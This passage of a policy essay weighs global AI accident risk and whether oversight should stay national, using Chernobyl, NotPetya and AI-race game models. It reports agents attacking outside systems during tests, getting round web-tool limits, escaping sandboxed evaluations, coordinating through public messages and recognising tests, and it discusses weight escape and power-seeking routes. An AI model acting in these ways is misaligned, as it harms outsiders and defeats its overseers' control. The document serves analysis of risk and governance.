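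The test conditions partly explain what happened. In some runs, AISI had set up the task incorrectly, and the agent concluded that it couldn't complete the task by permitted means. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. But agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulated copies to examine whether Mythos 5 had thought that everyone involved was part of a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were not real, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model which answers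 questions about harm correctly will act on its answers.

Anthropic has also found smaller incidents in its own tests and everyday work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes agents that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data, or got round limits on their own web tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

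These harms were all small, and none came close to a global accident. The rate in AISI's test is also a poor guide to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few tasks involve breaking into something. The incidents are better evidence about the first step, because they involved several kinds of task and nobody had asked the agents to target outsiders.

A developer can take months to discover that its model has broken into other organizations' systems. In four earlier incidents, Claude models, the family that includes Mythos 5, got into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, found only three of the incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered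 it seven months later, in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which suggests that such events were rare. Sweden learned of Chernobyl within two days without Soviet help because fallout sets off any radiation detector it reaches, but an AI agent's actions on a foreign server can look like ordinary internet traffic.

### Copied or escaped weights

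A model's weights could be stolen, but they could also get out by accident if an employee published them or an agent copied them to an outside computer.

Copying the weights would only be the first step. A frontier model needs expensive specialised chips, so somebody would have to host the escaped copy, or it would have to obtain computing power and pay for it. The copy would then have to run for long enough to do harm without the owner of the chips noticing anything wrong. To become a lasting problem, it would also have to make new copies faster than people removed them. Developers can make the first step harder by limiting how much data leaves their servers, and cloud companies can interrupt the later steps by checking who rents large numbers of chips.

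Programs much simpler than a frontier AI model have spread worldwide by copying themselves. NotPetya, malicious software that attackers released in Ukraine in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage and spread so fast that defenders had almost no time to react. It was an attack rather than an accident. Its victims rebuilt their networks, and software updates closed the flaws it had used. A frontier model that could find new flaws for itself would be harder to eliminate, but unlike NotPetya, it could not run on ordinary office computers, so it would have far fewer places to spread.

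Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. If one of these models turns out to be dangerous, the developer can release a better one but cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) add that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, so governments may not notice problems in advance. Published weights are therefore hard to contain, though publishing them does not make a model dangerous.

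### Failures that pass between agents

Companies now run AI agents in teams, where one agent's messages, code or results become another's input. A failure can spread through these teams only if it changes how the next agent behaves, and if each affected agent affects more than one other, on average, before somebody corrects it. The failure can spread globally only if agents are connected across companies and borders.

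If each affected agent affects 0.8 others on average, a failure that starts with one agent reaches about five in total and dies out. If each affects 1.2 others, the fortieth round alone adds about 1,500 agents, and the growth continues until the failure runs out of agents to reach or people intervene. Gomez and colleagues take this reasoning from the study of epidemics. It does not apply to fallout, because one contaminated field does not contaminate others.

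Gomez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers planted false information in one agent. The information persisted, and other agents that received it treated it as verified fact.

The researchers did this on purpose, but an agent's own mistake might spread to others the same way, and correcting the first agent might then not be enough. Operators can keep teams apart and restart affected agents from a clean state.

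In AISI's July test, one agent influenced others over the open internet by leaving public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind. Gomez and colleagues also cite a 2024 simulation in which a single manipulated image could compromise up to a million connected agents. But that image was designed as an attack, and an accidental failure would probably spread less efficiently.

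The closest precedent comes from finance. In May 2010, a large sell order on the US stock market set off trading programs that reacted to one another, and almost $1 trillion of market value disappeared within fifteen minutes. Prices soon recovered. Exchanges now use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Companies could pause groups of AI agents in the same way, but they would have to choose the limits beforehand, because fifteen minutes is too short for officials in several countries to agree on a response.

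### Lasting control of resources

An AI system that held on to money, computers or infrastructure against people's wishes would be the hardest failure to reverse, but it would also require the most things to go wrong. The system would have to pursue an aim its developers did not intend and people would want to stop. It would have to collect resources without revealing this aim, or people would have to hand them over because the system seemed useful. People would have to miss the danger until the system had enough copies, money or influence to survive a shutdown attempt. It would then have to hold out against governments, which control police forces and can cut off electricity and network connections.

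People who worry about this argue that almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after being switched off. A system might therefore seek power even if nobody trained it to. The argument assumes that AI systems will have long-term aims, which is uncertain. The agents in AISI's test used deception in pursuit of a short-term goal, which was to finish a set task. This supports part of the argument, but the agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

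Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also find no clear agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Before a system gains such control, developers can limit its access to what its task requires and monitor how it uses that access. Afterwards, a government could still cut the power to data centres in its own country, but it would need help with copies running abroad. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes a framework that matches responses, including circuit breakers and stronger containment measures, to classes of incident. The framework leaves out international coordination, which the paper lists among its most significant limitations.

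No AI system is known to have taken lasting control of anything important. The evidence that one could consists of small behaviours that might one day combine, while the evidence for the shared-model route includes a worldwide failure of ordinary software.

### Degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to the end of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to separate these meanings. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to compare. They placed each scenario by its severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees:

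- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Under this scheme, the incidents of 2026 were deviations at most. A global AI accident could be bounded, because a failure can seriously harm most countries and still end. The scheme has no obvious category for a system that permanently controlled part of the world's infrastructure without killing everyone. Its two scales are also less separate than they look, because the researchers used economic impact as a proxy for both.

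Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause bounded or strict loss of control. That malfunction could be misalignment or an ordinary fault. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarises the study, compares every later change in the systems or their use to another roll of the dice. On this view, loss of control will eventually occur unless people keep preventing it.

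That conclusion depends on how the odds change over time. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is about 63 per cent. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2 per cent. Apollo's argument therefore works only if safety fails to improve fast enough to offset the growing power and reach of AI systems. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering and politics that does not follow from the dice analogy.

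### Four layers of reversal

The severity of an accident also depends on how much of it people can undo. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers as part of a larger set of tests for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The table below applies these layers to Chernobyl and to a hypothetical escaped model.

| Layer | What people must be able to do | Chernobyl | An escaped copy of a model |
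|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stop the process that is causing harm | The main release ended after about ten days | Possible if people find and stop every running copy |
| Control | Direct, change or shut down the system | The wreck was dangerous but could not act or move | The developer cannot direct a copy on somebody else's computers |
| Technical state | Restore the system and its data | Reactor 4 was lost for good; the caesium slowly decays | The developer still has the original; victims need clean backups |
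| Society | Restore institutions, trust and ordinary life | Millions still lived on contaminated land twenty years later | Depends on what the copy did before people stopped it |

Recovery from an AI failure takes longer to assess at each layer. Engineers may know within hours whether they have contained the failure, but need days or weeks to learn whether they have regained control. Technical repair can take months, and the effect on society may not be clear for years.

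Gomez and colleagues express the damage at each layer as a number, *D*, the fraction of the change that people cannot undo. It runs from 0, for full recovery, to 1, for none. They put *D* into a simple estimate of the total cost:

cost = (C × N × D) + R

Here *C* is the basic cost for each affected person or organisation, *N* is how many there are, and *R* is the cost of restoring a workable state. Suppose a failure hits 2,000 companies at $1 million each, and recovery costs $100 million. The total is $200 million if *D* is 0.05 and $1.9 billion if *D* is 0.9. On the first day nobody may know which value of *D* is right, so under the framework, officials should use the highest one that fits the early reports and lower it later. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when an action might do permanent damage and better information is on the way, it is worth paying something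 to keep other options open.

One of the framework's rules seems too strict. It sets *D* to 1 for both the technical state and society if people cannot restore control, on the ground that neither can recover without it. That makes sense for a system that keeps doing damage, but a developer could permanently lose control of one stolen copy while everyone else repaired their systems and carried on, much as companies did after NotPetya.

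The framework's main example is a Russian propaganda network called Pravda, which publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Some of these articles are now in the data that developers use to train chatbots. In an audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Developers can block individual websites, but new ones appear, and no single body controls all the affected models. Removing the material completely would mean retraining models across the industry, which Gomez and colleagues consider so costly that the damage is effectively irreversible. That may be too pessimistic, since developers regularly replace their models anyway. The campaign was also deliberate, but accidental errors in shared training data would be just as hard to remove.

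Some AI failures are easier to reverse than nuclear ones. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup in an afternoon, while Pripyat has been empty since 1986. But the worst case could be worse with AI, because a system that keeps copying itself or acting could do more damage after the original fault has been repaired. Fallout leaves permanent damage, but it is heaviest near the reactor and fades.

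### How likely is a global accident?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for doubting that such a failure is likely in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that new AI abilities change the world slowly, because companies must first build products around them and other organisations must then reorganise their work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, a system that badly misunderstood what people wanted would therefore fail at many small jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one.

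Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that even a very intelligent system can do only what its access allows, and that people can limit that access, monitor the system, build in ways to stop it, and use AI for defense. They accept that accidents will happen, but they expect the methods that made other technologies safer to work for AI too. They would rather make society resilient than plan around an uncontrollable superintelligence.

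The AISI incident partly supports this. A software maintainer's normal caution stopped the worst attempt, and AISI ended the tests within an hour of the alert. But AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Gradual adoption protects people only if those who grant access keep up with what the systems can do, and in this case even specialists in AI risk failed to keep up.

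Models that behave differently when tested are another problem for the doubters, because such a model could do well at small jobs and still fail at a large one. The doubters can answer that years of reliable work are harder to fake than a test. This is a good answer for a model that stays in use for years, but a weaker one when developers replace models every few months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It found that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not at levels that would make one possible. It describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is and gives no single probability. The report appeared in February 2026, before the incidents of that summer, and models have improved since.

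Governments have begun to prepare without settling the question. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). This is evidence that officials take the danger seriously, but not that a catastrophe is likely.

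Part of the disagreement comes from multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong. Someone who gives each a probability of 80 per cent, once the earlier ones have happened, gets about 33 per cent overall, while someone who gives each 30 per cent gets about 0.24 per cent. Moderate differences at every step can therefore make the overall estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

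Safeguards can also fail together. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. If the same weakness defeats all three, they will fail together one time in ten. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the techniques developers use to make AI systems safe would fail independently, because developers increasingly rely on several imperfect techniques at once.

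A worldwide failure that people could repair within weeks requires few disputed assumptions. It could happen if enough countries relied on one model, and the CrowdStrike outage came close with ordinary software. A permanent failure is much more doubtful. Experts disagree about whether AI systems will develop lasting aims of their own, and whether they will learn to evade monitoring before monitoring improves. They also disagree about whether companies and governments will hand over access that they cannot take back, and whether one weakness could defeat many safeguards at once. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in models from different companies, which is some evidence for concern about shared weaknesses.

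## Do the reasons for national control hold for AI?

A country that keeps its reactors safe mainly protects its own people, and its neighbours benefit too. This was the most useful of the five reasons for leaving reactor accidents to national regulators, because it gave other countries some reason to trust a regulator they could not control. It would be a weaker reason for AI if an accident could be global, because most of the victims would live in other countries.

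### A small share of a very large loss

In the home-share model, a government pays for a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it prevents at home. Suppose, for illustration, that a global AI accident would do $100 trillion of harm and that 5 per cent of this would fall on the country where it started. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by half a percentage point would save the world $500 billion on average, but that country only $25 billion.

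The government will still pay for many precautions, since testing, monitoring and a well-staffed regulator would probably cost less than $25 billion. But it will refuse any precaution that costs between $25 billion and $500 billion, although the world as a whole would gain. For example, if holding back its best models for a year cost the country $100 billion in lost business, the government would let them be released, even though the delay was worth $500 billion to the world.

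The home share depends on what people lose. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but about a quarter of its economic output. If the harm were proportional to output, the precaution would save the United States $125 billion and the delay would be worthwhile. Few other countries have close to a quarter of the world's people or output.

None of this applies to an AI failure that stays in one country. If a hospital's software recommends the wrong doses, nearly all the harm falls on the hospital's patients, and their government has about as much reason to prevent it as the world does.

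### Would a country protect itself anyway?

Defenders of national control can reply that the share of the harm that falls at home hardly matters if the accident might destroy the country. A government facing that risk should be careful without pressure from other countries.

Jones (2025) quantifies this reply in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts with the value US agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. His main case assumes that AI poses a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could halve it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national output each year on reducing the risk, even if nobody cares about future generations. Across ten million simulations with different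 assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make more cautious assumptions and reach a similar conclusion. They consider a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion, of which the AI part would be perhaps $10 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They find that the package is worth at least $646 billion to the United States alone, using the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life and discounting heavily because the benefit comes later.

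So a selfish government should do much more than governments do now, and the reply is right about cheap precautions, but it does not cover expensive ones. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their figures, the United States should not buy it alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost should. The rest of the world has more than twenty times as many people as the United States. Even if their governments valued a life at a tenth of the American figure, the measure would be worth nearly $2 trillion to the world.

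Jones also assumes that developers will build the technology, and calculates only how much to spend on making it safer. The calculation does not show that a country would slow down while a rival was catching up.

### What a race does to self-interest

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. In the model, the winner takes everything, and a disaster would hurt both countries equally.

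Suppose the prize is worth $10 trillion, deployment costs $1 trillion, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each country $100 trillion. On average, the country that goes first gains $9 trillion from the prize, loses $10 trillion to the disaster and pays $1 trillion for deployment, for an expected loss of $2 trillion. If its rival goes first, it gets no prize but still faces the disaster, so its expected loss is $10 trillion. Going first is therefore $8 trillion better than coming second, even though the country expects to lose money either way.

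If the disaster were ten times worse, going first would cost $92 trillion on average and coming second would cost $100 trillion. The difference is still $8 trillion, because the disaster counts equally on both sides:

advantage of going first = (chance of success × prize) − cost of deployment

A worse disaster therefore makes neither country more cautious. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region runs from about $1.1 trillion to $12.2 trillion in the first version of this example and extends to about $112 trillion in the version with the worse disaster.

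Under nuclear deterrence, a country that holds back from a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In Tan's race, by contrast, holding back adds no safety because the rival deploys anyway.

The result gets worse if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the other's only 80 per cent, although they can't both be right. With the $100 trillion disaster, the advantage of going first rises from $8 trillion to $18 trillion. A worse disaster now increases the advantage, so the government that fears AI most may have the strongest reason to hurry.

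Tan's conclusion depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the loser gets almost nothing. If the second country received 45 per cent of the prize in the first example, neither would want to go first. The other is that the rival will deploy even if the government waits. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, a sensible government would wait and lose nothing rather than deploy and lose $2 trillion.

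Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study an earlier decision, when two states can still choose whether to race or pause. In their model, the prize is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful mental work. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses gives up speed but makes its system safe. The choice between racing and pausing depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

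For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds. If the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 1.6 times the value of winning, each state does best to pause as long as the other pauses. But if the other is racing, a state should pause only if the harm would exceed about 8.9 times the value of winning. Between these thresholds, both states would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

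The two models disagree less than they seem to. In Tan's model, a disaster is equally likely whoever deploys first, so restraint achieves nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful winner prevents the catastrophe, so restraint can help. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), published a year earlier, also supports restraint. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does but race if the other races.

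Even in these hopeful models, states still need outside checks. A state in a trust dilemma holds back only if it believes its rival is holding back too, and it has little reason to take the rival's word. A purely selfish government might therefore want international inspectors in its rival's laboratories and accept them in its own.

There may also be less of a race than people think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and warns that this could goad Beijing into one. Roussel and colleagues quote an opposing view from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plan is not the Chinese government's, but American officials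 may react as if it were without checking.

### Misjudged risk and private gain

A government will not pay to avoid a danger it does not believe in. In Jones's model, the best level of spending falls to zero if the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent and nothing else changes. The best level was also zero in about a third of his simulations, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to say which government's estimate is right. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control, and the rest thought it less likely.

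Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They point to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and to the safety institutes that followed. But this trend has partly reversed. Rost reports that Britain and the United States declined to sign a statement on AI safety in Paris in February 2025, and that the United States withdrew from joint testing with other countries' institutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a 2023 American rule requiring companies to tell the government about the safety of powerful models ended when the presidency changed hands.

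AI companies have even less reason for caution than their governments, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. For a company worth $1 trillion, the precaution that saves the world $500 billion and the home country $25 billion saves only $5 billion. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes this as a public goods problem, because everyone benefits when a company builds a more robust system, but the company bears the cost of going slower. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, conclude that governance below the level of the state, such as voluntary cooperation among companies, reduces some risks but is insufficient when the rewards to individual actors are too tempting.

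A strong national regulator could correct the company's incentives, as it does with reactor operators, but only up to the country's own interest, which in this example is still a twentieth of the world's. The argument from harm at home therefore holds for local AI failures and for protections against global ones that require little sacrifice. It fails for precautions that require a large sacrifice, such as delay, which a race makes both most necessary and least attractive.

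### The least careful country

The risk of a global AI accident depends on what every country does. Suppose five countries each have a 1 per cent chance of starting one, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then about 4.9 per cent. If four of the countries cut their own risk to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 1.4 per cent, and most of what remains comes from the fifth. Even if the four shut down their AI industries completely, they would still face a 1 per cent risk from the fifth.

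Reactor risks add up in the same way, but when a careless country has a reactor accident, it suffers more than other countries do. A global AI accident would harm careful countries as much as the careless one.

The fifth country also has a reason to stay careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how countries benefit when others restrain dangerous AI but want to stay free to develop it themselves. The fifth country's risk might rise if developers moved there to escape the rules elsewhere. If it reached 3 per cent, the total would be about 3.4 per cent, and the four careful countries would have lost more than half of what they gained. If it rose above about 4.5 per cent, their caution would have made the world less safe.

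The countries' beliefs matter here as much as their interests. Suppose the true chance of disaster from a new model is 10 per cent, and five governments estimate it at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 per cent. Each would allow the model if it thought the risk was below 5 per cent. Their average estimate is right, but the government that estimates 2 per cent allows the model, and everyone bears the risk. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse, in which the people who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead.

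The calculation overstates the risk in one way, because it treats the five countries' risks as independent, although safety methods can spread between countries. If the four careful countries publish a cheap way to keep models under control, the fifth will probably use it, because it doesn't want an accident either. Only a few countries can build frontier models at present, which also limits how many could cause an accident. But because there are so few, excluding even one, particularly the United States or China, would leave much of the risk in place.

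### When an accident is also diversion

The second reason for dividing nuclear oversight was that a government can't be trusted to check whether it is diverting nuclear material, but it wants to avoid accidents, as its neighbours do. With AI, the two problems sometimes occur together.

Suppose inspectors find a copy of a restricted model running in an undeclared data centre. A government may have put it there in breach of an agreement, or the model may have copied its own weights there without permission. The inspectors would see the same chips and files either way. An AI agreement could let them report the copy without proving how it got there, as nuclear safeguards do with missing plutonium. But what to do next would depend on the cause. A government that cheated could switch the copy off, while one that had lost control might urgently need help finding other copies and might be too embarrassed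 to ask for it.

A company could also release a model whose safeguards don't work, and criminals could use it to attack a power grid. The attack would be deliberate, but the safeguard failure that made it possible would be an accident. The attack would not quite be diversion in the nuclear sense, because the state would not have moved the model to a forbidden use. An inspector who wanted to prevent such misuse would still have to test how well the safeguards worked, as a safety regulator does.

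Accident and diversion overlap most seriously when a government knowingly runs a reckless project. It may believe that superintelligence would give it lasting military superiority and accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it has promised to stay below some limit, continuing in secret is diversion, even though other countries fear an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that countries might sign safety agreements and carry on through classified programmes or private companies. If the government has made no promise, it breaks no rule, but other countries are in the same position as if it were secretly building a bomb. They share the danger while it gains from the project, and its safety inspectors work for the people who decided to take the risk.

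| Case | Is there an accident? | Is there diversion? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a widely used model stops payments in many countries | Yes | No |
| A model copies its weights to an undeclared data centre | Yes | No, but it looks the same to an inspector |
| Criminals get past the weak safeguards of a released model | The safeguards failed by accident; the attack is deliberate | Not by the state |
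| A state secretly exceeds an agreed limit and loses control | Yes | Yes |
| A state secretly moves chips to a military project, which works as planned | No | Yes |

The first and last cases show that the old distinction still has some use. Counting chips would not reveal a flaw in a payments model whose owner had declared everything, and a perfect safety test would not show that a military system that worked safely was breaking a treaty. Mistakes and cheating also call for different responses. Inspectors deter cheating by exposing it, but a company is more likely to report an honest mistake if it expects help instead of punishment.

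For reactors, it was reasonable to assume that a government wanted what its neighbours wanted, and this is still reasonable for ordinary AI products. It is not reasonable for a frontier project that promises a large military or economic lead, because the government may have chosen to accept the danger. Other countries then have nearly as much reason to distrust its safety inspectors as its weapons inspectors.

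### Nobody can weigh a model's behaviour

The third reason for national control was that inspectors can measure plutonium but have to use judgement to assess safety. By this argument, the case for national control should be even stronger for AI, because AI systems are harder to test than reactors.

Rost points out that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes even if the plant's operators know much more than they do. Tests of an AI system can show that it has a dangerous ability, but they can't prove that it lacks one. In one set of results that Rost cites, frontier models recognised tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy.

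But national regulators face the same difficulty. Before 1986, a country with experienced reactor engineers could claim to know its plants better than a foreign visitor would. No country has that kind of experience with frontier models, and the people who know them best work for the developers. Rost credits Britain's AI Security Institute with publishing more about its tests than any voluntary scheme, but as of early 2026 even the institute relied on companies for access and could not block a release.

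The lack of a good test is therefore a reason to expect less from any inspector, national or international, so it doesn't strengthen the case for national control. If anything, it is a reason for countries to share the few people who know how to test these systems, since a small country would struggle to assemble a team alone.

Some things about AI are easier to measure. The United Nations scientific advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists facts that countries might check about each other's developers, including their safety tests and results, what people use a system for, and the amount and speed of its computing power. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to plutonium, because inspectors from rival countries can count the same chips and get the same number. They can use that number to estimate how large a system a country could train, but it helps very little in predicting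 whether the system would obey its operators.

A workable agreement might therefore let international inspectors count chips and confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, without asking them to certify that a model is safe. This is close to how nuclear oversight is divided, but it is based on what people can measure rather than on a difference between accidents and diversion. The agreement would have to change as the tests improved.

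### Secrets and sovereignty

States kept control of reactor safety partly because an outside body that could close a reactor would have power over a country's electricity. Frontier AI may matter more to a country's economy and armed forces than any one reactor, so governments will probably defend their control of it at least as hard.

AI also involves more valuable secrets than nuclear power does. A foreign inspector who learns how a reactor works would still have to build one, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has almost everything that the developer spent billions of dollars to make. The United Nations brief calls for countries to check each other's developers without exposing such information. If the methods work, they would remove much of the objection to foreign inspection, but nobody has yet shown that they would satisfy two rival intelligence services.

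The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that international coordination also limits national sovereignty, requires long negotiations among countries with different values, and leaves governments less room to experiment or to fit the rules to their own institutions. These drawbacks exist even when everyone is honest. If one country tries strict licensing and another relies on liability, each can learn from the other. They lose that chance if both must adopt a compromise.

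Sovereignty can also be a reason to cooperate, though. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe from the worst AI risks unless they cooperate. Most countries have no frontier developer. Their regulators can control how people use a model at home, but they have no say in whether somebody abroad trains a dangerous one. Under national control, a foreign government decides how much danger people in these countries will face.

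The argument from sovereignty is thus a good guide to what the United States and China will refuse, as it was when governments rejected binding rules for reactors, but it is a much weaker justification for national control of AI than it was for national control of reactors. A country next to a badly run reactor could complain that its neighbour was imposing a risk on it. Every country could make that complaint about frontier AI, because an accident could affect countries far from where it began.

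### Learning from accidents that may not leave a second chance

After an ordinary AI failure, people can find the cause, repair the system and tell others, as engineers did after Three Mile Island. Repairs are easier than they were with reactors, because a developer can correct every copy on its own computers within hours, while rebuilding a fleet of old reactors takes years. When an AI agent attacked outsiders during tests in July 2026, the testers stopped the runs and published what had gone wrong. National regulators can learn from such incidents as long as developers report them.

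Learning from faults is harder when AI models change every few months. Several Soviet plants used the same RBMK design for years, so a fault at one was a clear warning about the others. A fault in one AI model may disappear in its successor, or return in a form that the old test misses. Lessons from a weak system may also not apply to a stronger one that can hide what it is doing.

The argument fails altogether for an accident that people cannot undo. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, and if an AI system permanently took control of important resources, governments would have little chance to improve the rules afterwards. Learning from experience would then depend on whether smaller disasters come first and whether governments respond to them.

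Tan expects that such warning shots would not slow an AI race, because the winner would still take everything. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) see more use in a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, they suggest that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only when a crisis makes the consequences of doing nothing too serious.

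In Tan's model, a warning could still have some effect. A frightening accident might persuade both countries that their systems have only a 50 per cent chance of being safe, instead of 90 per cent. In the earlier example, this cuts the advantage of going first from $8 trillion to $4 trillion. Both would still race, but a smaller transfer from the winner to the loser would be enough to stop them. An accident could also lead governments to negotiate and so change the game they are playing, which the model does not consider. Chernobyl led governments to negotiate in 1986, though mainly over the rules for warning and helping other countries.

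It would be reckless to count on learning from the first serious AI accident, because it might not be small enough to learn from, and national regulators would have no control over its size. Learning from accidents supports national control of the many AI failures that people can repair, but the rest require precautions beforehand.

### Four tests for international rules

The five reasons come from nuclear history, so they might miss something that matters for AI. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) ask instead what gives states a reason to make rules together. They use four tests: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can move to escape strict rules, whether some countries lack the ability to regulate, and whether incompatible national rules cause problems.

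A global AI accident meets the test of cross-border harm. AI differs more sharply from nuclear power on the test of escape. An electricity company cannot move its reactor away from its customers, but an AI company can train a model in one country and sell it in another over the internet. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes the resulting contest as a series of moves in which a government regulates, companies comply or try to evade the rules, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules beyond its borders. A large market such as the European Union can extend its rules because companies want to sell there, but a small country usually can't. Companies are also limited in where they can move, because a frontier developer needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which few places can supply.

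Countries also differ greatly in their ability to regulate. Rost notes that 14 of the EU's 27 members had named no national authority under the EU's AI Act by the deadline, and these are mostly rich countries with experienced officials. Incompatible rules seem the least urgent of the four problems for preventing accidents. But if countries used different tests, a developer might pass the easiest and advertise the result, and investigators might struggle to see that incidents in several countries had the same cause.

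Dennis and colleagues applied their tests to nine areas of AI policy. They found strong benefits from international rules in five: overseeing companies that supply computing power, tracing where content came from, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution, and bias reduction. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, which co-published the report, concludes that governments should handle these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

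By these tests, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and managing risk are all strong candidates for international rules, even though they are safety work, which nuclear rules leave largely to the state. Oversight of computing power, which is closer to safeguards, is also a strong candidate. The tests therefore don't support the idea that international bodies should check for diversion but not deal with accidents.

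These criteria identify areas where international cooperation would be useful, but they do not show how much power it needs or that an international regulator should license models. In some of these areas, countries could gain most of the benefit by agreeing on common tests for models or a common form for incident reports, while their own regulators kept the power to decide.

### The case for leaving AI safety to states

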